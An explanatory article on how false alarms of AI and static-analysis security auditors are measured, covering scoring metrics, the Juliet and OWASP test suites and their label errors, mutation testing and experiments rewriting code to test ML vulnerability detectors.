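# Measuring false alarms in AI security auditors with mutants, injected bugs and patched code

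## What a false alarm is and why clean code is hard to certify

An AI security auditor is an AI model, or an agent built on one, that examines source code and reports vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use to crash a program, read its data or take control of it. Some of its reports will be false alarms, or false positives, which describe flaws that the code does not contain. Somebody has to spend time finding out that these reports are wrong. False alarms can also lead to missed flaws, because annoyed assessors may switch off the rules that produce many of them. *Evaluating Bug Finders* (Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues, 2015), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), noted this problem in static analysers, which look for flaws in code without running it. Much of what researchers know about measuring false alarms comes from work on such tools.

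To count false alarms, an evaluator needs code known to be free of the flaw in question, which is much harder to get than code known to contain it.

### One report, true or false

Suppose an auditor reads zstd, a compression library, and reports that the function `ZSTD_buildCTable` stores a byte in the output buffer before checking for room. A caller who supplies too small a buffer could then make the library write past its end. The report is true if some input makes the function do this. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes such an input. Its AI agent rebuilt the library as it stood just before a security fix, adding a sanitizer, which is instrumentation that detects illegal memory accesses as a program runs. When the agent compressed specially constructed data through the library's public interface, the library wrote one byte just past the end of a 192-byte buffer. On the fixed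 version, the same input produced only an error code for a buffer that is too small.

The fix also changed three other functions, but only by adding debugging messages. The agent attacked these too, and the disputed lines ran without a fault. An auditor that reported the same overflow in any of the three would be raising a false alarm.

Scoring is not quite simple even here, because a correct report may not match the catalogue. The vulnerability has a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of individual vulnerabilities, that describes it as a race condition, a flaw in which the outcome depends on the timing of concurrent operations. Zhang and Chen found a missing size check instead. A scorer who went by the catalogue would therefore reject an accurate description of the flaw. A milder form of this problem arises with CWEs, the catalogued types of weakness. One tool may call a flaw a stack-based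 buffer overflow and another may call it an out-of-bounds write, and both are right. To allow for this, Delaitre and colleagues merged the types into 24 broad groups before scoring.

Some reports also can't be classed as simply true or false. *Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis Tool Expositions* describes how NIST's team sorted 879 warnings about two large real programs into five categories: exploitable vulnerabilities, quality problems that deserved a developer's attention, true but insignificant findings, false warnings, and warnings of unknown correctness. Whether the quality problems count as false alarms depends on what the auditor claimed to have found.

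### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

For a given flaw and piece of code, a test of a detector (any tool that reports flaws, AI or not) has four possible outcomes.

| | The code contains the flaw | The code does not contain the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **The detector reports it** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP), a false alarm |
| **The detector does not report it** | False negative (FN), a miss | True negative (TN) |

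Evaluators summarise the counts in a few rates:

- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of flawed cases that the detector reports: TP / (TP + FN).
- Specificity, or the true negative rate, is the share of clean cases on which it raises no alarm: TN / (TN + FP). One minus specificity is the false positive rate.
- Precision is the share of its reports that are right: TP / (TP + FP). One minus precision is the false discovery rate, FP / (TP + FP).

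Recall depends only on the flawed cases and specificity only on the clean ones. Precision depends on both, so it changes with how common flaws are, even when recall and specificity stay the same.

In an invented example, a codebase has 50 vulnerable functions and 10,000 clean ones. An auditor with a recall of 80% and a specificity of 95% reports 40 of the vulnerable functions and raises 500 false alarms on the clean ones. Only 40 of its 540 reports are right, a precision of about 7%. Perfect recall would raise the precision only to about 9%, with 50 true reports among 550. Raising the specificity to 99.5% instead would cut the false alarms to 50 and raise the precision to about 44%. For nine in ten reports to be right, the auditor could raise only about four false alarms on the 10,000 clean functions, a specificity of roughly 99.96%.

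In general, if *p* is the share of cases that contain the flaw,

precision = (*p* × recall) / (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)).

When *p* is small, the second term in the denominator dominates unless specificity is very close to one.

The same auditor would look excellent on a test with equal numbers of flawed and clean cases. Given 1,000 of each, it would make 800 true reports and 50 false ones, a precision of 94%. Delaitre and colleagues warned about this. In real software only a small fraction of similar-looking places are vulnerable, whereas test collections tend to hold about as many flawed places as fixed ones. A tool that flagged every place in such a collection would still be right half the time. (Their remedy, the discrimination rate, gives credit for a flawed case only if the tool stays silent on its clean counterpart.)

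Precision is easier to estimate on real code, because an evaluator has to check only the reports. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) did this for both traditional and AI-based detectors. The researchers sampled up to 300 reports for each tool on each project, 6,442 in all, and used the AI coding agent Codex to judge them. They then checked 621 by hand, finding 197 true and 424 false, and Codex's verdicts were about 94% accurate. They concluded that the AI-based detectors had high false discovery rates in real projects. But this method cannot measure specificity, which requires counting the clean functions on which a tool raised no alarm, because nobody has established which functions are clean.

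### Why a failed search proves little

An input that triggers a flaw proves that the flaw exists, and anyone can rerun it to check. A run that doesn't fail can't prove that the code has no flaws, because the next input might trigger one.

In *On the reliability of programs*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra calculated how long it would take to test every multiplication his university's machine could do. The machine multiplied pairs of 27-bit numbers, a much simpler task than a compression library performs, yet there were 2<sup>54</sup> possible multiplications. At about 2<sup>14</sup> per second, trying each of them once would take some 30,000 years. He concluded that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent.

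A search can find nothing even when the code has a flaw. Zhang and Chen list three reasons: incomplete coverage, limited inputs and an unsuitable oracle, which is the procedure for deciding whether a flaw has shown itself. Their zstd case illustrates the last two. The stray byte appeared only when one of the compressed tables ended exactly on the last byte of the buffer and the input had a particular repetitive form. The byte was written to whatever memory came next, so without the sanitizer, even an evaluator who ran the right input would have seen no crash or error.

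For this reason, Zhang and Chen do not accept a failed attack as proof that a function is clean. Before their agent may overturn a "vulnerable" label, it must show that the function under test is the complete original and that both the function and the disputed line ran. It must save an input aimed at the suspected flaw, along with full logs and a script that replays the run. The oracle must be capable of detecting the flaw, and the agent must record what the search covered and why it stopped. Besides passing these seven checks, the agent must give a reason, grounded in the source code, why the flaw does not arise there, such as an existing guard that handles the dangerous case.

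They applied these rules to 35,849 functions that three widely used datasets label vulnerable. The agent confirmed a flaw in 57.2% of them, rejected the label for 19.0%, and left 22.3% "attacked but undecided". The remaining 1.5% never produced a usable run. In a blinded review of 281 of the agent's rejections, human experts supported 272, so the strict rules seem to produce trustworthy negatives. But a capable agent with modern tools still could not settle more than a fifth of the functions, and an evaluator who took those failures as proof of clean code would have mislabelled an unknown number of them.

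There are a few narrow ways around the asymmetry. If a function accepts only a small, finite set of inputs, an evaluator can try them all, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out in qualifying Dijkstra's remark. Dijkstra himself proposed reasoning from a program's internal structure, which can cover cases that no test will reach. Some static analysers take a similar approach. NIST calls an analyser sound if all its definite findings are correct, including findings that a weakness is absent. *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023) states that two such tools, Astrée and Frama-C, met NIST's criteria for sound analysis on a large collection of small test programs. However, the general problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer in all cases. A successful proof also covers only the kinds of flaw it addresses.

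### Free of this flaw, or free of any flaw

"Clean" can mean that a piece of code lacks one particular flaw, or that it has no flaws at all. An evaluator can sometimes show that a particular flaw is absent. Zhang and Chen's rejections show this only for the suspected flaw, under the conditions tested. Showing that code has no flaws at all would require ruling out every type of weakness, including types that nobody thought to look for.

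A scorer who treats a list of known weaknesses as complete can count correct reports as false alarms. NIST tested Astrée and Frama-C on Juliet, a collection of programs with weaknesses planted at documented places. At a NIST workshop in 2019, toolmakers reported that they had also found unintended weaknesses in Juliet. A detector that reported one of these would be right, but a scorer who used only the list of planted weaknesses would mark it wrong.

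NIST's teams have dealt with this by narrowing what they score. On Juliet they considered a warning only if its type matched the type of weakness that the test program was about, and in the later exercise Delaitre and colleagues analysed only warnings related to the known bugs. This makes the labels easier to defend, since the evaluator never has to claim more than that one flaw is absent. But the other warnings go unscored, so an auditor could report many unrelated flaws without foundation and its measured false positive rate would not change.

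### What NIST asked of test material

Between 2008 and 2015, NIST ran five rounds of its Static Analysis Tool Exposition. NIST supplied test programs, and toolmakers ran their analysers on them and sent back the results. Delaitre and colleagues used this experience to identify three properties that test material should have.

A test set must be large and varied to give statistically significant results. It needs many instances of each type of flaw, or one unlucky miss will distort a tool's score, and it needs many clean cases too. If an auditor raises no alarm on 100 clean functions, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which would mean 300 false alarms on the 10,000 clean functions in the earlier example.

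Ground truth is knowledge of where all the flaws are. An evaluator who knows of only some flaws can still estimate recall on those. To count false alarms, the evaluator must also know that the rest of the code does not contain the reported flaw, and the absence of a flaw is harder to establish than its presence.

The third property is relevance, meaning the material resembles software people actually write. Delaitre and colleagues found that several analysers were generally more precise on generated Java test programs than on two real Java applications. Specificity measured on easy clean code may similarly overstate how well a detector performs on real software.

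The ideal test material would be a large body of production software in which somebody has identified every defect. Delaitre and colleagues wrote that no such material existed and that making it would "consume immense resources". Test cases that combined relevance, ground truth and plenty of data were "out of reach", although any two of these were available. Large production programs are relevant and provide plenty of data, but nobody knows all their flaws. Real programs with publicly reported vulnerabilities are relevant and have some ground truth, but they provide too few cases. When NIST's researchers later searched the whole bug tracker of Wireshark, a network analyser with a large code base, they found 49 usable vulnerabilities. Generated test programs provide many cases with known flaws, but they aren't realistic.

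In its next exposition, which ran from 2018 to 2023, NIST tried to get all three at once by adding known bugs to real software. It did not fully succeed, because the tools found the added bugs at different rates from the bugs already there. Delaitre and colleagues concluded that the added bugs needed to be more realistic.

Researchers who need labelled code have mostly used four kinds of material, each with a drawback. Purpose-built test cases are small programs written in two versions, one with a given flaw and one without it. Mutants are copies of a program, each with one small deliberate change. Injected bugs are flaws that researchers deliberately add to an existing program, called the host. Fix pairs are two versions of the same real code, from just before and just after someone fixed a vulnerability in it.

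## Purpose-built test cases with a flawed and a clean version

An evaluator who writes a program can decide where its flaw goes and write a safe version alongside it. The US National Security Agency's Center for Assured Software did this on a large scale to measure static analysers for C, C++ and Java. *Source Code Analysis Tool Evaluation*, a presentation by Merced from the Center, lists three difficulties with using real code instead: telling whether each finding is correct, identifying errors that the tools did not find, and finding code that covers a broad range of constructs. The first two make it hard to count false alarms and misses, respectively.

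### How a Juliet case works

The Center first released its collection, the Juliet test suite, in December 2010. Boland and Black's *The Juliet 1.1 C/C++ and Java Test Suite* describes an early version with over 81,000 small programs covering 181 CWEs. Version 1.3, from October 2017, has nearly 93,000. Each case has one intended flaw, usually in a page or two of source code, and most cases also contain similar code without the flaw. Juliet's users call the flawed code "bad" and the clean code "good".

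One example uses `strcpy`, a C function that copies a string into a buffer without checking whether it fits. In the bad code, the buffer is too small, so the copy runs past its end. In the good code, the buffer is large enough, so the same call is safe. Because `strcpy` appears in both versions, a tool has to compare the sizes of the string and the buffer to tell them apart.

The Center repeated the same flaws in many settings (Black, 2018, *Juliet 1.3 Test Suite*). One setting puts the code inside `if (5 == 5)`, a condition that is always true. Others pass data between functions or spread a case over several files. These variants test how far a tool can follow a program's logic, but they also make the cases far from independent. One group of 432 integer-overflow files combines three data types, three sources of input and 48 variants. A tool that handles the basic pattern may get most of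 the group right, so success on all 432 is weaker evidence than success on 432 unrelated programs.

### The discrimination rate

In the methodology for its study of analysis tools, the Center argued that precision and recall can make a crude tool look good. Suppose a tool flags every `strcpy` it sees. On pairs like the one above it finds every flaw, so its recall is 1. It also flags every safe copy, so half its reports are wrong and its precision is 0.5. A common way to combine the two figures is the F-score, their harmonic mean:

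F-score = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67.

A text search for the word `strcpy` would have an F-score of 0.67, even though it does not distinguish safe copies from unsafe ones. A tool that checked buffer sizes, found half the flaws and raised no false alarms would have the same F-score, with a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 1.

To fix this, the Center scored the bad and good code in each case together. A tool is credited with a discrimination when it reports the flaw in a case's bad code but not in its good code. The discrimination rate is the number of discriminations divided by the number of flawed cases. The tool that flags every `strcpy` gets 0, while the one that checks sizes gets 0.5. The rate cannot exceed recall, because every discrimination includes a true report.

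An evaluator can't calculate the discrimination rate from the total numbers of true and false positives, because the totals don't show which reports came from the same case. For example, two tools might each be tested on ten cases that each contain one bad and one good function, and each tool might produce five true positives and five false positives. The first tool flags both functions in five cases and neither in the other five, so it has no discriminations. The second flags only the bad function in five cases and only the good function in the other five, so it has five. Recall, precision and specificity are 50% for both tools, but their discrimination rates are 0% and 50%.

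The second tool's result also shows a weakness in the discrimination rate. In half the cases, the tool flagged the clean version and missed the flaw, but the rate scores this the same as flagging neither version. A tool that flipped a coin for every function would earn a discrimination in about a quarter of such cases, so a rate of 25% may be due to chance alone.

NIST still reported discrimination rates when it moved from Juliet to injected bugs. Researchers now score AI models in a similar way on vulnerable functions and their fixed versions.

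The Center's document uses "false positive rate" to mean one minus precision instead of the usual one minus specificity, and the two can differ greatly. The tool that flags every `strcpy` has a rate of 50% by the Center's definition, although it raises an alarm on 100% of the clean code. On real software, the Center's figure tends to be the higher of the two. The imaginary auditor that raised 500 false alarms on 10,000 clean functions and made 40 true reports has a false positive rate of 5% in the usual sense and 93% in the Center's.

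### Reports of other flaws

A small program written to show one flaw may contain others, which the Center calls incidental flaws. Some are unavoidable because of how the test case is built. In one Java case about integer overflow, some code is inside `if (false)` and can never run. Dead code is itself a catalogued weakness, and a comment in the program marks it as incidental. A tool that reports the dead code is correct, even though the case is about integer overflow.

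The Center therefore leaves reports of other flaw types unscored, as NIST did in its own tests on Juliet. A scorer could not rely on the suite's records to judge these reports because, according to Black, thousands of cases contain dead code that the records do not list.

### The OWASP Benchmark score

A second well-known suite is the *Benchmark* from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The first version, released in April 2015, had 20,983 test cases. Version 1.2 has slightly under 3,000 and runs as a web application that testers can also attack from outside. Each case is a Java servlet, a small program that answers web requests, and OWASP labels it as either a true vulnerability or a false positive for a single issue. One vulnerable case reads a cookie from the user's browser and puts its value, unchecked, into a query to a directory service.

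OWASP scores a tool by subtracting its false positive rate (the share of clean cases it flags) from its true positive rate (recall). This difference equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is known in medical testing as Youden's index. In OWASP's example, a tool that flags 98% of the vulnerable cases and 5% of the clean ones has an index of 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93, which OWASP reports as a score of 93.

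A tool that flags everything scores 1 − 1 = 0 on this measure, and so does a tool that flags nothing. Coin flipping scores about 0, and a tool that flags clean cases more often than vulnerable ones gets a negative score. Both imaginary tools in the ten-case example would also score 0, including the one with a discrimination rate of 50%.

However, very different tools can have the same score. A tool that finds 30% of the flaws with no false alarms scores 30, and so does one that finds every flaw but flags 70% of the clean code, which few developers would put up with. The score also does not depend on how rare flaws are. OWASP's example tool scores 93, but it has the same 5% false positive rate as the imaginary auditor, so fewer than one in ten of its reports would be right on that auditor's codebase.

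An overall score can also hide a failure on one type of flaw. In 2023 a user of SonarQube, a commercial analyser, posted Benchmark results in a reply to *Takeaways from building a SAST product*, an article by SonarQube's maker, SonarSource. (SAST, or static application security testing, is static analysis aimed at security flaws.) The overall score was about 46, from a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 24%. But on SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker tamper with database queries, both rates were 100%, so the tool had apparently flagged every case, safe or not. The user had repaired a broken conversion script to get these figures and suspected that something was wrong, so the results may not be a fair measure of SonarQube.

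### Disputes over the labels

People can still disagree about whether a purpose-built test case contains a vulnerability. Early versions of the Benchmark included cases in which data from a cookie was put into a web page, where it could run as a script. OWASP labelled these as false positives, reasoning that an attacker would already need a similar flaw to set the cookie. The makers of several tools, including Fortify and Burp, disagreed. OWASP saw good arguments on both sides and removed the cases in August 2015.

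SonarSource raised a larger set of objections in 2019. The company had been using the Benchmark, mainly its 1,572 cases about injection-type flaws, to develop a taint analyser, which tracks user-supplied data through a program to see whether it reaches a dangerous operation. The first version found 27% of the vulnerabilities and flagged 21% of the clean cases. After months of work the figures were 74% and 30%, and the company investigated why the false positive rate was still so high.

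Many of the alarms came from cases where a condition is always true or always false and the vulnerable code is on the branch that never runs. OWASP labels these cases clean, but SonarSource argued that a tool should report them because in real life somebody will eventually call the vulnerable branch. SonarSource also disputed some of the cases labelled vulnerable. In 78% of the path traversal cases, which test for a flaw that lets an attacker reach files they should not, the supposed flaw was creating a Java object that represents a file. SonarSource held that the danger begins only when the program reads or writes the file. Another 126 cases, outside the injection group, concerned "trust boundaries" and were not exploitable. The Benchmark's primary author had already proposed dropping them.

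SonarSource discarded 372 of the 1,572 injection cases. On the remaining 1,200, its analyser found 85% of the vulnerabilities and flagged 1% of the clean cases, for a score of 84. As a vendor, SonarSource had an interest in removing cases that counted against its product, and it excluded unreachable code partly because its analyser could not recognise such code. Its objection about trust boundaries carries more weight than the others because the author agreed with it.

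People disagree about whether a report of a flaw in unreachable code is a false alarm. The report is a false alarm if it claims that an attacker can exploit the program as it stands, but reasonable if it claims that the code is dangerous and should be fixed. OWASP judged by exploitability in a related dispute, about programs that replace the user's data with a fixed, harmless value before using it unsafely. It accepted that such code has a weakness and that a tool may point this out. But it counts the report as a false positive unless the tool lets users separate such weaknesses from exploitable vulnerabilities, because analysts with little time need to filter them out.

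### Errors in Juliet

Other labels were wrong. Between versions 1.2 and 1.3 of Juliet, NIST changed 21,552 files to correct problems, many of which users had reported. Black documents errors in both the bad and the good code.

Some of the bad code did not contain its intended flaw. In 96 cases, the program measured a string of multi-byte characters with a function meant for single-byte ones. This gave too short a length, so the program allocated too small a buffer, as the Center intended. But it then copied only as many bytes as the buffer could hold, so nothing overflowed. A tool that correctly reported nothing would have been marked as missing a flaw. Thousands of other cases, meant to let an attacker run system commands, did not work on Unix.

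Errors in the good code matter more for measuring false alarms. One set of cases squares a number supplied by the user, which can produce a result too large to store. The good version first checks that the number's absolute value is small enough, but this check can wrongly accept the most negative integer. A 32-bit integer runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the absolute value of the lowest number is one too large to store. On some systems, the absolute-value function returns that negative number unchanged, so it passes the check and the multiplication overflows. A tool that reported an overflow here would have been right, but a scorer using Juliet's labels would have counted a false alarm.

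NIST corrected checks of this kind in 576 cases. While writing up the changes, its staff found that the correction still failed for 64-bit integers, which affected 144 files. After the release, a user reported wrong checks in more cases, and NIST traced the problem to the group of 432 files described earlier, where a single mistake in a pattern had spread to every variant built from it.

Good code could also avoid the flaw its test case was about but contain a different one. In cases about null pointers, where a program tries to use an address that points nowhere, some of the good code used a variable's memory after the variable had ceased to exist. NIST corrected 168 files with this problem, but all 80 cases about type confusion, another weakness, still had it in version 1.3.

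NIST's staff found one error while investigating what they took to be false alarms. Tools had correctly warned that some variables had no initial value. In 294 files, the code set the first of two values twice and never set the second.

Black considers the most widespread problem in version 1.3 to be good code that avoids the flaw by using a fixed value. This occurs in thousands of cases and directly affects the discrimination rate. For example, one bad function reads a number from the user and adds one to it, which overflows if the number is already the largest possible. One of its good counterparts checks for that number first, as a programmer might. Another sets the number to 2 and never uses the input, which removes the flaw but also changes what the program does for every input. A tool can pass this second test by detecting the constant, even if it can't recognise a working safety check.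 For this reason, a critic whom Black cites thought that such "pseudo-fixes" tend to invalidate discrimination calculations. Black accepts them as a test of whether a tool can make the basic distinction between vulnerable and safe code, but points out that they look very different from repairs to real software.

### From small test programs to real code

Even if the labels were correct, the results might not carry over to real applications. OWASP says most of its cases are considerably simpler than real applications, which are harder to analyse. Many of Juliet's programs take no user input, and some crash whatever the input. Neither kind requires finding the rare input that makes a mostly working program fail, which is the problem an attacker faces.

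NIST's report on SATE V, its fifth tool exposition, also cautions against the artificial balance of synthetic suites, which have about one clean case for each flawed one. This balance inflates precision and makes discrimination easier. Suppose a tool doesn't flag 95% of clean places, and its errors are independent. It has a 95% chance of not flagging a single clean counterpart. If a real program had 20 similar safe places for each flawed one, the tool would have only about a 36% chance of flagging none of the 20.

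These test cases pose a further difficulty for AI auditors because the answers are public. OWASP publishes a spreadsheet with the correct verdict for every case. Juliet's file names begin with the number and name of the weakness, its function names often include "bad" or "good", and comments in the code mark the flaw and the fix. A language model reads these names and comments, which a traditional analyser ignores.

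Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, give this as a reason for not testing their AI-based vulnerability finder on either suite. They argue that both are probably in the training data of current models, so a high score may reflect memory instead of reasoning. They add that file names like Juliet's let a model infer the type of flaw without analysing the code. They did not measure either effect on these suites, although other researchers have found evidence that models memorise benchmarks. File names are also less of a problem than they suggest when the aim is to count false alarms. A file name reveals which flaw to look for but not which function has it, so a model that relied on the name alone would flag the good code along with the bad. The function names and comments are a more serious problem because they identify the clean version.

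In 2018 there was no plan for a Juliet 1.4. Black reported that the Center intended to generate future suites on demand, with a different set of tests for each user. A model could not have memorised the answers to a new set, but it might still recognise patterns carried over from the old ones.

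## Mutation testing

A researcher can change one thing in an existing program instead of writing small programs from scratch. Mutation testing, which Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward described in 1978, uses such changes to judge how good a set of tests is. A tool applies simple rewriting rules, called mutation operators, to turn one program into many mutants. A test "kills" a mutant if it passes on the original program but fails on the mutant. A mutant survives if every test passes on it, which may point to a gap in the tests.

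The C function below combines the first `count` bytes of a buffer into a checksum.

```c
int checksum(const unsigned char *data, unsigned size, unsigned count) {
    int sum = 0;
    if (count > size) return -1;
    for (unsigned i = 0; i < count; i++)
        sum ^= data[i];
    return sum;
}
```

One common operator deletes a statement. If it deletes the line that begins with `if`, the function no longer checks that the buffer holds enough bytes. A call that requests 12 bytes from a 10-byte buffer then reads two bytes past the end. A test that makes this call and expects −1 kills the mutant, but the mutant survives if the tests request only bytes that the buffer holds.

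Another mutation operator replaces one comparison with a different one. Changing `i < count` to `i != count` makes no difference, because `i` starts at zero and rises by one, so the loop stops at the same point. This is an equivalent mutant, which no test can kill. The two versions are equivalent only because the function uses `unsigned` integers. If it used signed integers throughout, a caller could pass a count of −1, and the original loop would stop at once while the mutant's loop would run off the end of the buffer.

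The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill, but researchers differ on whether to count equivalent mutants in the total. *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (2024) includes them, while *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) leaves them out. If a tool makes 100 mutants, 10 of them equivalent, and the tests kill 80, the score is 80% by the first definition and 89% by the second. The second is fairer, but someone has to work out which surviving mutants are equivalent.

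### Whether mutants resemble real faults

Mutation testing relies on two assumptions. The competent programmer hypothesis holds that programmers write code that is correct or nearly correct, so small changes can imitate most real mistakes. The coupling effect is that tests that catch simple faults also tend to catch complex ones. Coupling matters because mutants are simpler than real faults, as *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) points out.

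Researchers can check for coupling using faults that developers have already found. *The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches* (2023) describes one procedure, in which a mutant counts as coupled to a real fault if the only tests that kill it also reveal the fault. According to *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021), several large and rigorous studies have found that the coupling effect exists, but the evidence on the competent programmer hypothesis is inconclusive.

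Language models can also write mutants. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) say in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* that existing methods produce many mutants that are redundant or do not compile, and mutants with limited similarity to real bugs. Their method finds suitable examples to show the model and also fine-tunes it. It achieved what they call a real bug detection rate of 92.61%.

This evidence is about tests, which run a program and compare results. A detector that reads code could fail in different ways, so the coupling effect gives no assurance that one that catches simple mutants will catch complex vulnerabilities.

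### From judging tests to judging detectors

To evaluate a detector with mutation testing, researchers use the detector in place of the tests, and a mutant survives if the detector does not report it. Bonett, Kafle and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Flaws in Security-Focused Static Analysis Tools for Android using Systematic Mutation*, used a framework called μSE to do this and find out what Android analysers miss. The makers of these tools deliberately ignore some hard-to-analyse features to keep the tools fast and precise, but other omissions are undocumented or unknown even to the makers.

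μSE's "security operators" add the behaviour that a detector claims to find. The operator for data leaks inserts two lines of Java. One reads the phone's time zone, which stands in for private data, and the other writes it to the device log. The same operator can test any tool that looks for leaks. Ami, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Mutation-based Evaluation of the Soundness of Security-focused Android Static Analysis Techniques*, extended the framework and used four schemes for placing the leaks:

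- *Reachability* puts a complete leak at the start of every method and among the declarations in each class.
- *Complex reachability* also passes the data through extra steps, such as an array of strings, before writing it to the log.
- *Taint* reads the data in one method and writes it in another. Android always runs an app's `onStart` method before `onResume`, for example, so a leak split between the two will happen even though neither method calls the other.
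- *Scope* stores the data in a variable that several classes can see, and writes it to the log from more than one of them.

Ami and colleagues applied these schemes to 15 open-source apps, which gave 54,936 mutants. They then ran the apps automatically and kept only the 8,250 mutants in which they saw the data reach the log.

Ami and colleagues gave FlowDroid, a widely used leak detector, 2,026 mutants. It missed 987 of them, and the researchers traced these misses to 13 flaws in the tool. They found nine more flaws in a second tool, Argus, and three in a third, HornDroid. HornDroid's makers had proved it sound, which in this literature means that it misses no leaks (NIST uses the word differently). It crashed or timed out on 27 of 31 mutated apps, and missed 32 of the 46 leaks in the other four. The researchers also built a minimal app for each of the 25 flaws and ran seven tools in all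 on these apps. Every flaw turned up in at least one tool besides the one where it was first found.

One of FlowDroid's flaws was that it did not correctly analyse fragments, which are reusable parts of an app's screen. More than 90% of the leading apps that Bonett and colleagues surveyed used fragments. FlowDroid's developers accepted a patch from the researchers, but later releases still missed the leaks.

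The list of flaws is more useful than the number of surviving mutants. Hundreds of misses came from 13 causes, so FlowDroid's 49% miss rate on mutants is a poor guide to its miss rate on real apps.

μSE measures misses, not false alarms. Every mutant that the researchers kept really does leak data, so a report of that leak cannot be wrong. A tool that reported a leak in every method would kill every mutant. Ami and colleagues thought that mutation could also be used to evaluate precision, but left this to future work.

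### Changes that should not change the verdict

Mutation can reveal false alarms when the change preserves what the program does. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) set out the principle that a detector that classifies a piece of code correctly should classify it the same way after a change that does not affect whether it is vulnerable. If the original code is clean, the changed version is too, so an alarm that appears only after the change must be false.

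Rewriting can turn one clean function into many tests for false alarms, but the evaluator must already know that the original is clean. Otherwise, a changed verdict shows that the detector was wrong about one version but not which one. The new alarm might be correct, and the earlier silence a miss. An unchanged verdict is even less informative, since a detector that flags everything also gives every version the same verdict.

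The rewriting must also preserve behaviour on every input. Equivalent mutants are hard to identify because program equivalence, like the absence of flaws, is undecidable in general. Mistaking an equivalent mutant for a non-equivalent one, or the reverse, makes its label wrong.

Suppose a researcher deletes bounds checks from 100 functions and labels all the mutants flawed, but in 20 of them another check already stops the dangerous input. Those 20 are equivalent to the originals, and clean. A detector that reports exactly the 80 flawed mutants would score a recall of 80%, although its true recall is 100%. One that flags all 100 would score 100%, with its 20 false alarms counted as successes. Ami and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only mutants they had seen leaking data. They probably discarded some real leaks that their automatic runs did not reach, but they did not label the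 rejected mutants clean.

The opposite mistake is to treat a harmful change as harmless, as someone might with `i != count` in a function that uses signed integers. A correct report of the new flaw would then count as a false alarm. Published rewriting tools are not reliable enough to rule this out. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) tried to reuse 39 transformations meant to preserve behaviour, but could use only 16. Some of the others were written for different languages or purposes, and some made errors in edge cases. The paper suggested that a shared collection of transformations should come with proofs that they are correct.

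### Risse and Böhme's experiments

Risse and Böhme tested six detectors that are now far out of date. All were small language models that read one function at a time and labelled it vulnerable or not. Five came from the leaderboard of the CodeXGLUE benchmark, including the top two. The main dataset, from the same benchmark, has 26,400 C functions from the open-source projects FFmpeg and QEMU, with 45.6% of them labelled vulnerable. A second dataset, VulDeePecker, has 61,600 samples of C and C++ code.

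They wrote ten transformations:

- Four affect only comments or spacing: adding white space, adding a comment, removing all comments, and pasting code from the training set into a comment.
- Two rename things: the function itself or its parameters.
- Four alter the code: reordering the parameters, inserting code that never runs, moving the body into a separate function, and adding a call to an extra function.

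An eleventh picks one of the ten at random for each function.

Rewriting the test functions in these ways lowered average accuracy on the main dataset by 2.5 percentage points, from 65.7%. White space and new names made little difference. Pasting training code into a comment had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by 2.1 to 11.5 points depending on the model. Since a comment cannot affect what a program does, the models must have been relying partly on something other than the flaw.

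Training the models on code rewritten in the same way restored about 69% of the lost accuracy. But when the training and test code were rewritten differently, accuracy fell by 3.2 points, which was worse than with no rewritten training code. The models had learned to handle only the kind of irrelevant change they were trained on.

The average false positive rate on the main dataset rose 3.5 points from 13.1%, but the change varied widely between models. CodeBERT's rate rose 14 points from 2.6%, while VulBERTa's fell 3.6 points. The average on VulDeePecker barely changed.

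Risse and Böhme also tested the models on repaired code. For each of the 13,100 functions labelled vulnerable in the main dataset, they retrieved the version from just after its fix. The resulting collection of pairs, VulnPatchPairs, has 26,200 functions, half labelled vulnerable and half clean.

The models that were 65.7% accurate on ordinary test data were only 43.4% accurate on these pairs. A detector that gave both versions of every function the same verdict would score 50%, so a detector that scores lower got more pairs backwards than right. The best model reached 52.7%. The average false positive rate was 64.9%, about five times the rate on ordinary clean functions. Training on the pairs raised accuracy on them to 59.8%, but the models trained this way were only 55.9% accurate on the ordinary test data.

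There are two reasons for caution about the exact figures. Both test sets contain the same vulnerable functions, so each model's recall should be the same on both, but the published average is 71.5% on one and 75.4% on the other. The figures may come from different stages of training. The labels are also unreliable. Risse and Böhme checked 100 of the functions labelled vulnerable and found a vulnerability in 68 and none in 23. They could not decide on the other nine within ten minutes each. If a function had no flaw before it was patched, a detector that gives both versions the same verdict may well be right. Neither problem seems large enough to explain how often the models flagged repaired code.

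Rewriting ordinary clean functions caused a modest rise in false alarms in one experiment, while clean functions that closely resembled vulnerable ones caused a very large rise in the other. A false positive rate therefore means little unless the evaluator describes the clean code used to measure it.

### Tests on newer models

Many later studies rewrite only vulnerable code, because they focus on attackers who disguise a flaw to evade detection. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) and *LLMxCPG* (2025), which presents an AI-based detector, both give this reason. Results vary between studies. UniXcoder lost 4.3 points of accuracy in Risse and Böhme's main experiment, the most of any model, but its performance fell by an average of only 0.1% in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*.

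Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, included clean code. They rewrote 100 Juliet programs, covering five types of weakness, using 26 transformations. Every rewritten program had to compile, and two of the researchers checked that its behaviour was unchanged. Five failed at first and were revised. The researchers then asked ten language models whether each program was vulnerable and why, and gave credit for finding a flaw only if the explanation matched the known cause.

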